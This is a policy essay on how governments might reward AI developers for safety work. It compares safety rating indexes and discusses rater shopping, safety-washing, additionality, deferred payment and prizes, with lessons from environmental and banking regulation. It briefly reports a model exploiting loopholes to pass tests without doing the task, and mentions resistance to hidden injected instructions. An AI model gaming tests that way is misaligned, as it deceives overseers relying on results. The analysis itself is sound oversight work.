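Several private groups already rate AI developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collect the evidence, and seven outside experts grade it. Anthropic received the highest grade in July, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each.

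SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, rates companies' written plans for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these plans for SaferAI. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by Stanford researchers, scores companies on what they disclose about their models. The latest edition covers 13 companies (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

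| | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | Foundation Model Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Practices, test results, policies and public positions | Written safety frameworks | Disclosure |
| **Measurement** | Experts grade evidence from companies, researchers and the press | Staff compare each document with practice in industries such as nuclear power | Researchers check what companies disclose |
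| **Weights** | None fixed within a domain; the six domains count equally | Fixed for each of 65 criteria | 100 indicators |

The differences in scope are large. Two of the Future of Life Institute's indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A government might not want to pay for either. The institute also says it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. A developer could therefore spend $30 million on this protection without improving its grade.

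Indicators can differ in weight even when nobody sets the weights. In the AI Safety Index, the information-sharing domain has ten indicators, while the existential-safety domain, which concerns extreme risks from future systems, has four. If reviewers treat the indicators within each domain equally, each existential-safety indicator counts two and a half times as much towards the overall grade as each information-sharing indicator.

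Differences in measurement may be the most serious, as they were for ESG ratings. In July 2025, SaferAI gave xAI 57 percent and Anthropic 7 percent for how clearly their frameworks set a limit on acceptable risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). A year later, the institute reported no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Both findings could be right, because a company can write down a precise limit without employing anyone to enforce it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do.

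Raters can avoid this problem by testing the models themselves, but then a company's rating may depend on which model they test. The AI safety company Gray Swan runs a tracker with 17 benchmarks, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it was working on. But in 62.8 percent of cases, another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, exploited loopholes to score well without completing the task. The best model on that test did so in 0.8 percent of cases. A regulator rating Google would have to decide which model's result to use, or how to combine them.

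Outsiders cannot tell whether the AI Safety Index has a rater effect, because the Future of Life Institute publishes average grades and keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. If a government based a reward on the index, it should ask for the individual grades, with names removed if necessary. It could also assign different reviewers to different domains, so that one person's general opinion of a company affected only part of its rating.

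### Comparing the rankings

The easiest ratings to compare are from July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and SaferAI both scored the same five companies.

| Company | AI Safety Index score | Rank | SaferAI score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 1 | 35% | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2 | 33% | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 3 | 20% | 4 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 4 | 18% | 5 |
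| Meta | 1.06 | 5 | 22% | 3 |

The rank correlation is 0.7, about as high as for the two ESG agencies that agree most closely. But with only five companies, two raters who ranked them at random would agree at least this closely about 12 percent of the time. The raters also aren't independent. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence for one of the six domains, so some of the agreement may come from shared information.

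Both raters put Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead of the other three companies. They disagree about the order of those three, whose SaferAI scores are within 4 points of each other. A reward for the top two companies would have gone to the same developers under either rating, but the third recipient of a reward for the top three would have depended on which rating was used.

Comparisons with the Transparency Index are even weaker. A blog post, *Do know about the AI transparency index?*, gives the December 2025 scores as 32 for DeepSeek and 26 for Alibaba. DeepSeek also did slightly better in that month's AI Safety Index, with a D to Alibaba's D-. With only two companies, the indexes would agree on the order half the time by chance. By July 2026 Alibaba had moved ahead of DeepSeek in the AI Safety Index, so comparing that edition with the December Transparency Index would have suggested that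 the raters disagreed.

Researchers can't repeat the full ESG analysis for AI. They would need at least 64 companies to work out, from scores alone, how much weight a rater gives each of 64 attributes, and there aren't that many frontier developers. They can compare the published criteria, as above, but they can't calculate what percentage of the disagreement comes from measurement.

### Shopping for a favourable rater

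If the government accepted a rating from any recognised rater, developers could shop around, as they can with auditors. Suppose the developer in the earlier example could get ratings from three raters with unrelated errors and submit the best one. A careful developer would pass 97 percent of the time and a careless one 67 percent. The smallest sufficient reward would rise to $133 million and the government's expected payment to $129 million, more than twice what it would pay if it averaged the same three ratings.

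A developer that knows each rater's method can choose one that favors it rather than rely on luck. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) shows that in July 2025 Meta had the highest score of the five companies for risk identification (33 percent). Meta also had the highest score for risk analysis (36 percent). These two categories made up half of SaferAI's rating. A rater that covered only those two would have put Meta first, although Meta came third in SaferAI's full rating and fifth in the AI Safety Index.

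Choosing a rater for its weights can also pay off. On his website AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman (2025) scored companies on several categories, including planning for dangerous capabilities and sharing information about risks:

| Company | Planning | Sharing information | Average with 70% on planning | Average with 70% on sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 14% | 35% | 20.3% | 28.7% |
| Google DeepMind | 26% | 13% | 22.1% | 16.9% |
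| OpenAI | 0% | 32% | 9.6% | 22.4% |

The averages are illustrative and use only these two categories. Google DeepMind ranks first with one set of weights and last with the other, even though the companies' conduct is the same in both cases. Differences in weights explained little of the disagreement between ESG agencies, but weights can matter a great deal when companies' records are this uneven across categories.

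Developers could also try to influence a rater by paying for ratings, as bond issuers do, or by hiring the people who write them. A contributor to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) took a job at Google in October 2025. His colleagues had already settled the scores. He stopped working on the project, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. A government could require the same precautions from any rater whose scores affected a payment.

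A developer that can't choose its rater can still influence the evidence the rater uses. Five of the nine companies in the 2026 AI Safety Index answered the institute's survey, and those five received the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may improve a company's score. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not answer, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The institute also suggests ways for companies to raise their scores with "relatively modest effort". Some are demanding, but others mainly involve publishing a document, such as a whistleblower policy. Publishing a document can be useful, but it shouldn't raise a company's score as much as doing the work the document describes.

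To prevent shopping, the government should choose the raters and decide how to combine their scores before the raters collect any evidence. It should also avoid tying the reward to a single cut-off. OpenAI's score of 2.28 in 2026 earned it a C, because a C+ starts at 2.3. If all seven experts had graded every domain, OpenAI would have reached a C+ if one expert had raised one domain grade from a C to a B. That change would have been worth $50 million if the government paid that amount for a C+, but only about $600,000 if it paid $25 million for each point on the scale.

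Raters also change their criteria. The average score in the Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but Stanford University (2025) cautions that the researchers had revised the indicators and made several stricter. If a government had been paying companies that scored above 50, the average company would have lost its reward even if it had disclosed as much as before. When criteria change, the government could have raters score every company under both versions for a year and base that year's payment on the old criteria.

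## Recognising safety-washing and payment for nothing new

Ratings and audits depend partly on what developers choose to show. A developer can earn an undeserved reward by publishing only its good results, or by claiming payment for work it would have done anyway. Environmental regulators have dealt with both problems for decades, and researchers have often been able to check companies' claims against independent records.

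### Publishing only the good news

A developer can safety-wash by telling only part of the truth, without lying, relabelling its spending or picking a flattering benchmark. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, give the example of Royal Caribbean, a cruise line that cited its advanced wastewater treatment as a sign of its concern for the environment. Only 3 of its 26 ships had the equipment, and all three sailed in Alaska, where the law set the industry's strictest standards.

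In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a company has two activities, and each turns out well with probability r. Before it reports, the company learns each result with probability θ. It can withhold a result but can't lie about it, and outsiders can't tell whether a missing result is bad or unknown to the company. If the company reports only a success, an activist may investigate and will punish the company if it finds a hidden failure. The activist doesn't punish bad results or silence.

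The difficult case is a company that knows it has one success and one failure. For example, a developer might have tested its safeguards against two dangers and found that only one safeguard works. Suppose a working safeguard adds $50 million to the company's market value and a failed one adds nothing. If the developer reports both results, they add $50 million. Otherwise, the amount depends on what outsiders infer from the gap:

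| Chance that a safeguard works (r) | Chance that the developer knows (θ) | Reports both | Reports only the success, with no penalty | Reports neither, when omissions are punished heavily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | $50 million | $83 million | $64 million |
| 40% | 50% | $50 million | $63 million | $25 million |
| 80% | 90% | $50 million | $64 million | $29 million |

With no penalty, all three developers report only the success. If the expected penalty for this selective reporting rises to $50 million, they all stop. The second and third developers then report both results, but the first reports neither, because outsiders expect its safeguards to work and think it may not have the results yet.

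When the expected penalty is at least the difference in value between a success and a failure, companies with a success rate above 1/(2 − θ) stay silent about mixed results. Here θ is the chance that a company knows each result, so the cut-off is 67 percent when θ is 50 percent and 91 percent when θ is 90 percent. Smaller penalties reduce exaggeration but do not eliminate it, and companies with middling prospects are the most likely to keep exaggerating.

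Punishing exaggeration can therefore lead some of the best developers to publish less. Better internal monitoring reduces this problem, because outsiders become more suspicious when a company that should know its results doesn't report them. But companies in the model have no reason to pay for better monitoring, so a regulator might have to require it.

A government can also discourage silence by offering a reward that developers receive only if they disclose all their results. If it paid $20 million to any developer that reported both results, good or bad, the first developer would gain $70 million from full disclosure, more than it could gain from silence.

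The evidence for the model is incomplete. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, the major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to environmental issues in their annual reports. This fits the prediction that scrutiny makes companies with serious risks disclose more. The evidence that scrutiny silences good performers is weaker, and comes partly from interviews in which managers said they avoided publicising their good works for fear of seeming self-serving.

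### What American utilities claimed

In the 1990s, the US Department of Energy set up a voluntary registry where companies could report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. A future climate law might have given participants valuable credits for early cuts, so the registry was somewhat like a reward scheme. *Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared electric utilities' claims with their actual emissions.

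They could do this because utilities also had to report their fuel use to a federal energy regulator, and a power plant's fuel largely determines its carbon dioxide emissions. The sample covered 98 investor-owned utilities from 1995 to 2003, according to the authors' slides in EPA's *Benefits of Environmental Information Disclosure* (2011). As a group, the participants reported reductions, but their emissions rose, while emissions from the utilities that stayed out fell.

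An earlier version of the study examined 550 individual reports, of which 323 came from companies whose emissions had increased, according to the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007). The companies had generally followed the rules, which let them report on a single successful project without mentioning the rest of the business. They could also measure a reduction against a hypothetical level of emissions.

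The participants were larger than the other utilities, and many faced growing demand, so their emissions might have risen even without the registry. To allow for such differences, Kim and Lyon compared participants with non-participants that seemed about equally likely to join. They found that joining had no significant effect on carbon intensity, the emissions per unit of electricity. If the participants' managers also cared more about the climate, this method would have made the registry look more effective than it was. That makes the lack of a clear benefit more convincing, although it doesn't prove that the registry had no benefit.

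Utilities under more pressure from environmental groups were less likely to join, which fits the idea that scrutiny can lead to silence. But the earlier version of the study found the opposite, so this is weak support.

In 2006, the Department of Energy began requiring participants to report on the whole company. It explained that large companies regularly reduce emissions in some ways while increasing them in others, so nobody can judge a project without knowing the company's total. The Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association, accepted that reports might need stricter criteria if companies were to earn credits for them, but argued that company-wide reporting wasn't necessary.

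The department's reasoning also applies to AI. A developer that reports better safeguards on one model may have released three others without them, and a regulator needs a list of all four to judge the improvement.

### Measuring what companies leave out

A regulator can measure selective disclosure. A working version of Marquis and Toffel's *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* studied 4,750 listed companies headquartered in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007, using data from Trucost, a firm that estimates the environmental damage companies cause.

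The measure is the share of relevant indicators a company publishes minus the share of its total damage that those indicators cover. For example, a railway company releases 27 pollutants and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81 percent. If those 22 account for only 51 percent of the damage, the score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A positive score means the company has mostly published its less harmful impacts.

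The most damaging companies were less selective than others in what they disclosed. When estimated damage was one standard deviation higher, the selective disclosure score was almost half a standard deviation lower. This relationship was stronger in countries with more environmental groups per person and in countries with better protection for civil liberties, although neither factor had a clear effect on companies as a whole. Marquis and Toffel concluded that scrutiny discourages selective disclosure, particularly among companies that expect to be scrutinised.

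Companies with shares listed abroad also had lower scores, averaging −0.106 against −0.051 for the rest. Both averages are negative, so companies on average disclosed a larger share of their damage than of their indicators. Selective disclosure was therefore far from universal, at least by this measure.

The study has some limits. Trucost estimated damage largely from each company's revenue in different industries, so a company that was unusually clean for its industry could still look dirty. A company that published nothing got the same score, zero, as one that published everything. Leaving out the companies that published nothing barely changed the results, but a regulator using the score would have to treat them separately.

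A similar score for AI would need weights for different dangers. Suppose a developer publishes results for eight out of ten risk areas, but regulators think the other two account for 60 percent of the expected harm. The published results cover 80 percent of the areas but only 40 percent of the expected harm, so the developer's score is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Experts would disagree about the 60 percent, because there is no record of AI disasters to base an estimate on. Even so, the regulator could ask why the developer had left out those two areas.

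### How well AI developers keep their promises

AI developers also publish promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their promises to the US government from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, while the average was only about 50 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the companies scored zero.

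These scores are based on what companies disclosed. A zero for security may mean that a company did nothing, or that it did a lot but didn't disclose it, possibly to avoid helping thieves. A government that paid according to such scores would reward disclosure as well as safety.

A company can also keep its promises by making them easier to meet. In its July 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier safety commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

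The clearest example is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause. If the company did so because it feared falling behind, as it claimed, the original promise had depended on the unstated condition that its rivals would also slow down.

A developer may revise its policy in good faith after learning that a test doesn't work or that a threshold makes no sense, and continuing to pay for either would be wasteful. Anthropic also explained its change in public, which is better than keeping a promise on paper and ignoring it. But a regulator that checks developers only against their current policies will miss the change. Suppose a developer promises ten safety tests before each release, runs six, and then rewrites its policy to require only those six. Its compliance rises from 60 to 100 percent without any extra testing.

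### Whether to pay for a promise

Supporters of paying for published commitments can point out that a public promise gives employees, journalists and officials something to hold the company to. If governments reward only results, companies may prefer to promise nothing. Writing a detailed plan also takes work and may reveal gaps managers hadn't noticed.

However, the most important promises may go untested for years. Suppose a developer promises to pause if its model crosses a danger threshold, the chance of that is 5 percent each year, and a pause would cost $2 billion. The promise would cost a developer that meant to keep it an average of $100 million a year, but it would cost one that planned to break it almost nothing beyond some damage to its reputation.

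If the government paid $50 million a year for the promise, only the second developer would profit from accepting. The reward would attract the wrong company, and the government might not find out until the threshold was crossed.

American electric utilities show how long a promise can go untested. The Energy and Policy Institute's *electric utilities falling behind on emission reduction targets* examined 23 of the most polluting utilities. Almost all of them would have to cut emissions faster than before to reach their net-zero goals, and 11 had been cutting more slowly since 2017. The institute is a watchdog group that criticises utilities, but it used data the companies had reported themselves. The utilities could still meet their goals, so a government that had rewarded those goals when they were published wouldn't yet know whether it had wasted its money.

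A published commitment should therefore earn little more than the cost of writing it. The government can pay more for the parts it can check in an ordinary year, such as a promise to run certain tests before a release. It should judge the developer by the policy in force at the start of the year, unless the regulator has approved a change. For a promise to pause, the government could at least check the preparations, for example by finding out who has the authority to stop a training run and whether they have ever practised doing so.

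### Paying for what would have happened anyway

A developer can do exactly what it claims and still give the government nothing new, if it would have done the same work without the reward. Suppose five developers each receive $60 million for a safety programme, and three of them would have run theirs anyway. Additionality, the share of programmes that exist because of the reward, is 40 percent. The government has paid $300 million for two new programmes, or $150 million each.

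To calculate additionality, the regulator needs a baseline, which is an estimate of what developers would have done without the reward. Nobody can observe this directly, and the developer usually knows more about it than the regulator does. The developer also has a reason to make the baseline look low.

The emissions registry let companies use any year from 1987 to 1990, or an average of those years, as their historical baseline. Suppose an AI developer with the same choice had 40, 44, 47 and 42 serious safeguard failures in four earlier years, and 45 this year. It could choose the third year as its baseline and claim two fewer failures, even though it had about two more than its four-year average.

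Utilities also claimed credit for old work under a related voluntary programme called the Climate Challenge. According to NRDC, an environmental group that wanted binding limits instead, they reported energy-saving schemes that had begun well before the programme and that their customers had paid for. The industry's carbon dioxide emissions rose by 20 percent between 1990 and 1999. They might have risen even more without the programme, so the increase alone doesn't show that it had no effect. But the programme couldn't have caused savings from schemes that already existed.

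The best-known evidence on additionality comes from carbon credits. Under the United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism, projects in poorer countries earned credits for reducing emissions, and polluters in richer countries could buy the credits instead of making their own cuts. In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (2021), Calel, Colmer and colleagues examined 1,350 wind farms in India, looking for farms that had received credits even though they appeared more profitable than others that investors had built without credits. They estimated that at least 52 percent of the approved credits went to projects that would very likely have gone ahead anyway.

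These credits did more harm than a wasted subsidy would have, because they let a buyer emit an extra tonne of carbon dioxide for each tonne a wind farm had supposedly saved. If the saving would have happened anyway, total emissions rose.

If a government pays cash for AI safety work that a developer would have done anyway, taxpayers lose money but the public is no less safe. If it offers protection from lawsuits instead, the developer has less reason to be careful and the public gets no new safety work. A regulator should therefore demand stronger evidence that the reward will lead to extra safety work before it relaxes a legal rule than before it pays a modest grant.

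### When a reward creates more of the problem

A badly chosen baseline can also encourage companies to cause the harm they are paid to remove. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 produce waste HFC-23, a greenhouse gas thousands of times more powerful than carbon dioxide. Some of these factories earned credits under the Clean Development Mechanism for destroying the HFC-23. The credits were worth much more than the destruction cost, so factories had a reason to produce more of the gas.

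An AI regulator could make a similar mistake by paying developers to correct faults. If it paid $2 million for each correction and a typical correction cost $500,000, a developer would usually make $1.5 million per fault. The developer could earn more by checking less before an audit and leaving more faults for the auditor to find. To prevent this, the regulator should pay no more than the correction costs. It could also use records from before the scheme began to limit the number of corrections it pays for.

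### Checks a regulator can run

An AI regulator could compare claimed safety work with records made for other purposes, such as invoices from outside testers, bills from cloud providers and incident reports filed under other laws. The utility study worked because companies had already reported their fuel use for another purpose. If a developer claims 10,000 hours of outside testing but the testers billed it for 6,000, it should have to explain the difference.

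Records are especially useful when the company prepared them with the opposite motive. A developer may want to tell the government that its model refuses many risky requests and tell customers that it rarely refuses anything. The regulator can ask for the evidence behind both claims and check that both are about the same version of the model. Few AI companies have to keep public records as detailed as the utilities' fuel reports, so a government may need to require such records before it can offer a reward.

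**Bunching at thresholds can be a sign of safety-washing.** Relabelled research spending in China and false pollution readings in Gujarat both left suspicious clusters on the favourable side of a cut-off. There are too few AI developers to reveal such a cluster in a single year, but each may report dozens of test results. If the pass mark is 95 percent and 13 results fall within one point of it, the chance that 12 or more would be above the mark is about 1 in 600, assuming results are equally likely to fall on either side.

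Even a result this unlikely doesn't prove cheating, because the developer may have kept improving its safeguards until they passed, as the reward was meant to encourage. The regulator can find out more by giving new questions to the models that barely passed. If the developer trained on the old questions, most of these models will probably do much worse.

**Phase the scheme in.** If all developers become eligible on the same day, the regulator won't know whether later improvements came from the reward or from something else, such as a new law. If some start a year earlier, it can compare the two groups:

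| Hours of outside testing per model | Before | One year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers eligible at once | 200 | 350 | +150 |
| Developers still waiting | 220 | 310 | +90 |

The reward seems to have added 60 hours. Additionality would be 17 percent if the government paid for all 350 hours and 40 percent if it paid only for the 150-hour increase.

The regulator should use a lottery to choose which developers are offered the reward first. The utilities that joined the emissions registry differed from those that stayed out, and developers that volunteered for an AI reward would probably differ from the rest too. With only five developers, even a lottery can produce two very different groups. The regulator could instead introduce rewards for different kinds of safety work at different times for each developer, which would give it more comparisons.

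Phasing in the reward may also lead developers who are still waiting to postpone work until they can be paid for it, which would make the reward look more effective than it is. The regulator can discourage this by measuring the baseline over a period before it announced the scheme. If the scheme rewards some kinds of work before others, the regulator should also check whether developers moved staff from the unrewarded kinds to the rewarded ones.

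To find out what a developer has left out, a regulator should ask for a full list of its models, planned tests and known incidents before reading the results. It can then see whether a missing result is for a minor product or for the developer's most powerful model. It should also compare each report with the previous one, because a test that disappears may have started to give bad results.

Developers have good reasons for some omissions, such as keeping the details of weapons tests or security measures from people who would misuse them. A developer could then give the results to the regulator in confidence and publish only that the test took place. A developer that refused to do even this should not receive a reward for that area of safety.

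## Holding payment back until more is known

Evidence that a developer leaves out of its report may emerge later. A model that passed its review can cause an incident once millions of people use it. A second audit can find problems the first one missed, and outside researchers can find a way around the safeguards. A regulator that waits before paying can take this evidence into account.

A few years can reveal a lot about whether a credit rating was sound. If Moody's had been paid only for ratings that held up, it would have lost most of its income from the mortgage securities it gave its top rating in 2006.

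Delaying payment helps only while new evidence keeps arriving. Developers often replace a model within a year or two, and outsiders learn little more about it once customers stop using it.

### The price of waiting

A developer values a late payment less than an early one because the developer has other uses for the money, it might go bankrupt or merge with a rival, and the managers who decide on safety spending may expect to leave before the reward arrives. Suppose the developer discounts future money at 15 percent a year, while the government, which can borrow cheaply, discounts it at 4 percent.

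In the $40 million example, a careful developer passes with probability 0.9. Suppose this stays the same, but the chance of a false pass falls as evidence accumulates. The smallest reward in year t is then the usual one, increased by 15 percent for each year of delay:

R_t = 1.15^t × $40 million ÷ (0.9 − l_t).

| Payment date | Chance of a false pass | Smallest reward | Its value today to the government | Expected cost in today's money |
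|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.6 | $133 million | $133 million | $120 million |
| Year 3 | 0.3 | $101 million | $90 million | $81 million |
| Year 6 | 0.2 | $132 million | $104 million | $94 million |

Of the three dates, year three is the cheapest time to pay. By then the gap between careful and careless developers has doubled to 0.6, which more than makes up for the delay. Over the next three years the gap widens only to 0.7, while the reward must rise another 52 percent to compensate the developer for waiting. The false-pass rates are invented, so a regulator would have to estimate how quickly mistakes in AI reviews come to light.

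A developer that did everything right might also fail the later review if someone invents a new kind of attack after the model's release. If that risk lowered a careful developer's chance of passing in year three to 0.75, the reward would have to be $135 million instead of $101 million. Reviewers should therefore judge developers by what a careful developer could have known and done at the time.

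Governments may break their promises, too. Congress, for example, never passed a climate law that gave credits to the utilities in the 1990s emissions registry. If the developer thinks there is only an 80 percent chance that a future government will pay, the year-three reward rises to $127 million. If the developer puts the chance below about 68 percent, a government that intends to pay would do better to pay now.

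The government can make its promise more credible by giving the money to an independent trustee at the start. At 4 percent interest, $90 million would grow to the $101 million the government needs in year three.

A developer must still fund $40 million of work while it waits for payment, which could exclude smaller companies. The government could instead reimburse the audited costs immediately and defer only the bonus. In the earlier example of a combined payment, the bonus for passing was $30 million. If the government paid it in year three, the bonus could be $23 million, which is worth $20 million today. Deferral saves less here because the original bonus is smaller.

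### When the theory says to pay

In *Only Time Will Tell*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021) analysed this trade-off for a hidden action whose consequences emerge gradually. In their theory, waiting never leaves the principal with worse information, because the principal can always ignore the later evidence.

They measure how informative the evidence is using the record that most strongly suggests the agent did the work. If passing is that record, its informativeness is 1 − l/h. In the $40 million example, this is 0.33 now, 0.67 in year three and 0.78 in year six. Dividing by 1.15/1.04 for each year of delay, to account for the agent's extra impatience, gives 0.33, 0.49 and 0.43. The principal should pay when the discounted figure is highest, which here is year three. Dividing $40 million by each discounted figure gives the expected costs in the table.

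The principal should wait as long as informativeness grows faster than the cost of waiting. Here waiting costs about 10.6 percent a year, while informativeness grows by 26 percent a year until year three and by 5 percent a year after that.

The answer changes if the developer needs a larger profit before it will take part, perhaps because the reviews would expose trade secrets. Suppose it insists on an expected gain of $50 million after paying for the programme. A single payment in year three would have to be $152 million, at an expected cost of $122 million in today's money. The government could instead pay $67 million for passing the first review and $51 million for a good record in year three. Both schemes make the work worthwhile and give the developer its $50 million, but the second has an expected cost of $101 million rather than $122 million. The 2019 version of *Only Time Will Tell*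 explains that two dates can be better than one because the early payment mainly persuades the agent to take part, while the late one makes use of the better evidence.

The same version includes an example in which early success is a bad sign. An agent that works for the long term fails with probability 2/3 in the first year and 4/9 in the second, while one that pursues quick results fails with probability 1/2 in each year. The best evidence of long-term work is therefore a failure followed by a success. Similarly, an AI developer that improves its monitoring might report many incidents in the first year and few in the third, so a reward based on the first year alone would favour a developer that did not look for incidents.

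The theory assumes that the principal can commit to paying and that the agent acts only once. But safety work continues after release, so a developer that has secured its reward may stop monitoring the model. Paying in instalments would preserve some of the incentive to keep monitoring.

### Bankers' bonuses

Banks have the longest experience with deferred rewards. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, a banker could collect a bonus for a loan that looked profitable, years before the borrower defaulted. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, adopted principles for reducing the incentive to make such loans, and many countries then regulated the timing of bonuses.

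The rules rely on two tools, malus and clawback. A bank applies malus when it reduces a bonus it has promised but not yet paid, and clawback when it demands the return of money the banker already has.

Britain was stricter than most countries. It first required banks to defer part of their senior staff's bonuses for at least three years, and in 2015 it raised the minimum to seven years for the most senior managers. A parliamentary commission had recommended up to ten years. Banks complained that the long wait made it hard to recruit people from abroad and from other industries, such as technology.

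In October 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, cut the minimum deferral period to four years for everyone covered by the deferral rules. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) describes the change as a cut from eight years to four, because it includes the time, up to a year, that managers previously had to keep deferred shares after receiving them. Senior managers can now receive the first instalment after one year instead of three. Banks must now defer 40 percent of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60 percent of the rest, rather than 60 percent of the whole of a large bonus.

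For a senior manager with a £1 million bonus, the deferred part falls from £600,000 to £468,000. If the bank pays it in four equal instalments, only £234,000 is left to withhold after two years. Under the old rules, the bank could still have withheld the full £600,000 at that point.

The PRA defended the change with data on how long banks took to discover problems. According to its *PS21/25* (2025), 70 percent of the bad outcomes came to light within four years of the decisions that caused them, but fewer than half within three. The earlier consultation paper, *CP16/24*, calls these findings indicative rather than definitive. They probably make discovery look faster than it is, because the data can't include problems that nobody has found yet. Between 2011 and 2017, for example, banks faced fines and compensation claims over payment protection insurance mis-selling that dated back at least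 a decade.

An AI regulator shouldn't copy the four-year waiting period, since bank loans and AI models fail in different ways. But it could collect the same kind of data, recording when each developer made a mistake and when someone discovered it, and set a waiting period based on the time between the two.

### Whether deferral makes banks safer

Withholding money has proved much easier than taking it back. The FSB (2021) found that banks commonly withheld pay (malus), but that clawback was "not widespread". *Legal and regulatory challenges to the use of compensation tools* (FSB, 2024) reported that the legal obstacles persisted. Clawback often led to long court battles, and labour law ruled it out in some countries.

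Even when banks use malus to cut some employees' deferred pay, they usually don't cut senior managers' pay. The PRA found that no senior manager lost anything in 80 percent of such cases. It has since required banks to consider cutting the pay of managers responsible for the area where the problem arose.

Longer deferral also seems to have changed the form of pay. In a Bank of England staff study that the PRA cites, Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022) linked it to higher total pay and a larger share in fixed salary, which a bank can't reduce after a failure. The study's pay findings don't show whether bank staff took fewer risks.

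There are theoretical reasons to doubt that they did. In *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2021), Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp argue that shareholders profit from risks when they expect a government bailout, and that they decide everything about bankers' pay that the rules leave open. If a rule delays bonuses, shareholders can change the salary or the size of the bonus until bankers again earn more by taking risks. In their model, moderate deferral reliably reduces risk only if bankers have attractive job offers elsewhere, and very long deferral always increases it. They recommend first making shareholders put more of their own money at risk.

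This objection applies less to a reward the government pays to an AI developer, because the government sets the terms. But it would apply to a law that made developers defer their executives' bonuses. A board that wanted a fast release could give the executives more shares, so that the deferred bonus had little influence on their decisions.

### Paying now and taking the money back

A government could also pay a developer immediately and reserve the right to take the money back later (a clawback). If clawbacks always worked, this would cost the government less than delaying payment, because a careful developer would accept a smaller payment if it didn't have to wait.

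In the $40 million example, a careless developer passes the first review with probability 0.6, and later evidence exposes half of these false passes by year three. Let k be the chance that the government then recovers the reward. The developer discounts the possible repayment by 1.15³, or about 1.52, so the reward must satisfy

R × (0.3 + 0.3k/1.52) ≥ $40 million.

| Chance of recovering the money (k) | Smallest reward, paid now |
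|---|---|
| 100% | $80 million |
| 73% | $90 million |
| 50% | $100 million |
| 25% | $115 million |
| 0 | $133 million |

Waiting until year three costs the equivalent of $90 million today, so clawback is the better choice only if the government expects to recover the money at least 73 percent of the time. The banks' experience suggests that recovery rate is optimistic, although a company can't use labour law to resist repayment as an employee can. The government could improve its chances by subtracting the debt from the developer's later rewards. A bankrupt developer would still repay little, so the government should hold back payment from companies whose survival is in doubt.

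### Paying only for a result

With a prize, the government announces what it wants and pays when someone achieves it, so it doesn't have to observe anyone's effort. SafeBench, a private competition for new safety benchmarks, worked this way on a small scale.

Prizes have to be large because competitors bear the risk of failure. Suppose a research project costs $10 million, takes three years and has a 20 percent chance of success. At a 15 percent discount rate, the prize must be at least $76 million. The government's expected cost is only $13.5 million in today's money, because it usually pays nothing. This is $3.5 million more than a grant covering the project's cost, but a researcher could spend the grant on something else.

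An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product, or subsidise its sale, if someone develops it. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Companies already had suitable vaccines in late development, so the commitment mostly gave them a reason to build enough factories. The case is therefore weaker evidence that such commitments can bring about new research than that they can expand production.

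A government could promise to pay $20,000 for each of the first 5,000 licences that hospitals and public agencies buy for a tool that detects attacks on AI agents. The tool would first have to pass a secret test. If it passed but was too slow for everyday use, few hospitals or agencies would buy it and the government would pay little, whereas a prize for passing the test would have to be paid in full.

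Both kinds of reward work only for results that the government can describe in advance:

| Result | Test to announce in advance | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights that are hard to steal | A named outside team fails to copy them in 60 days with a fixed budget | Real thieves may have more time or help from staff |
| Safeguards against weapons requests | The model refuses 99% of new harmful requests and answers 95% of similar harmless ones | Users may find approaches that the testers didn't try |
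| A method for finding hidden behaviour | It picks out the altered model in ten pairs of models | Behaviour that testers plant may be easier to find than behaviour that arises in training |
| Fast incident response | The developer contains three surprise drills within an hour each | A real incident may be of a different kind |

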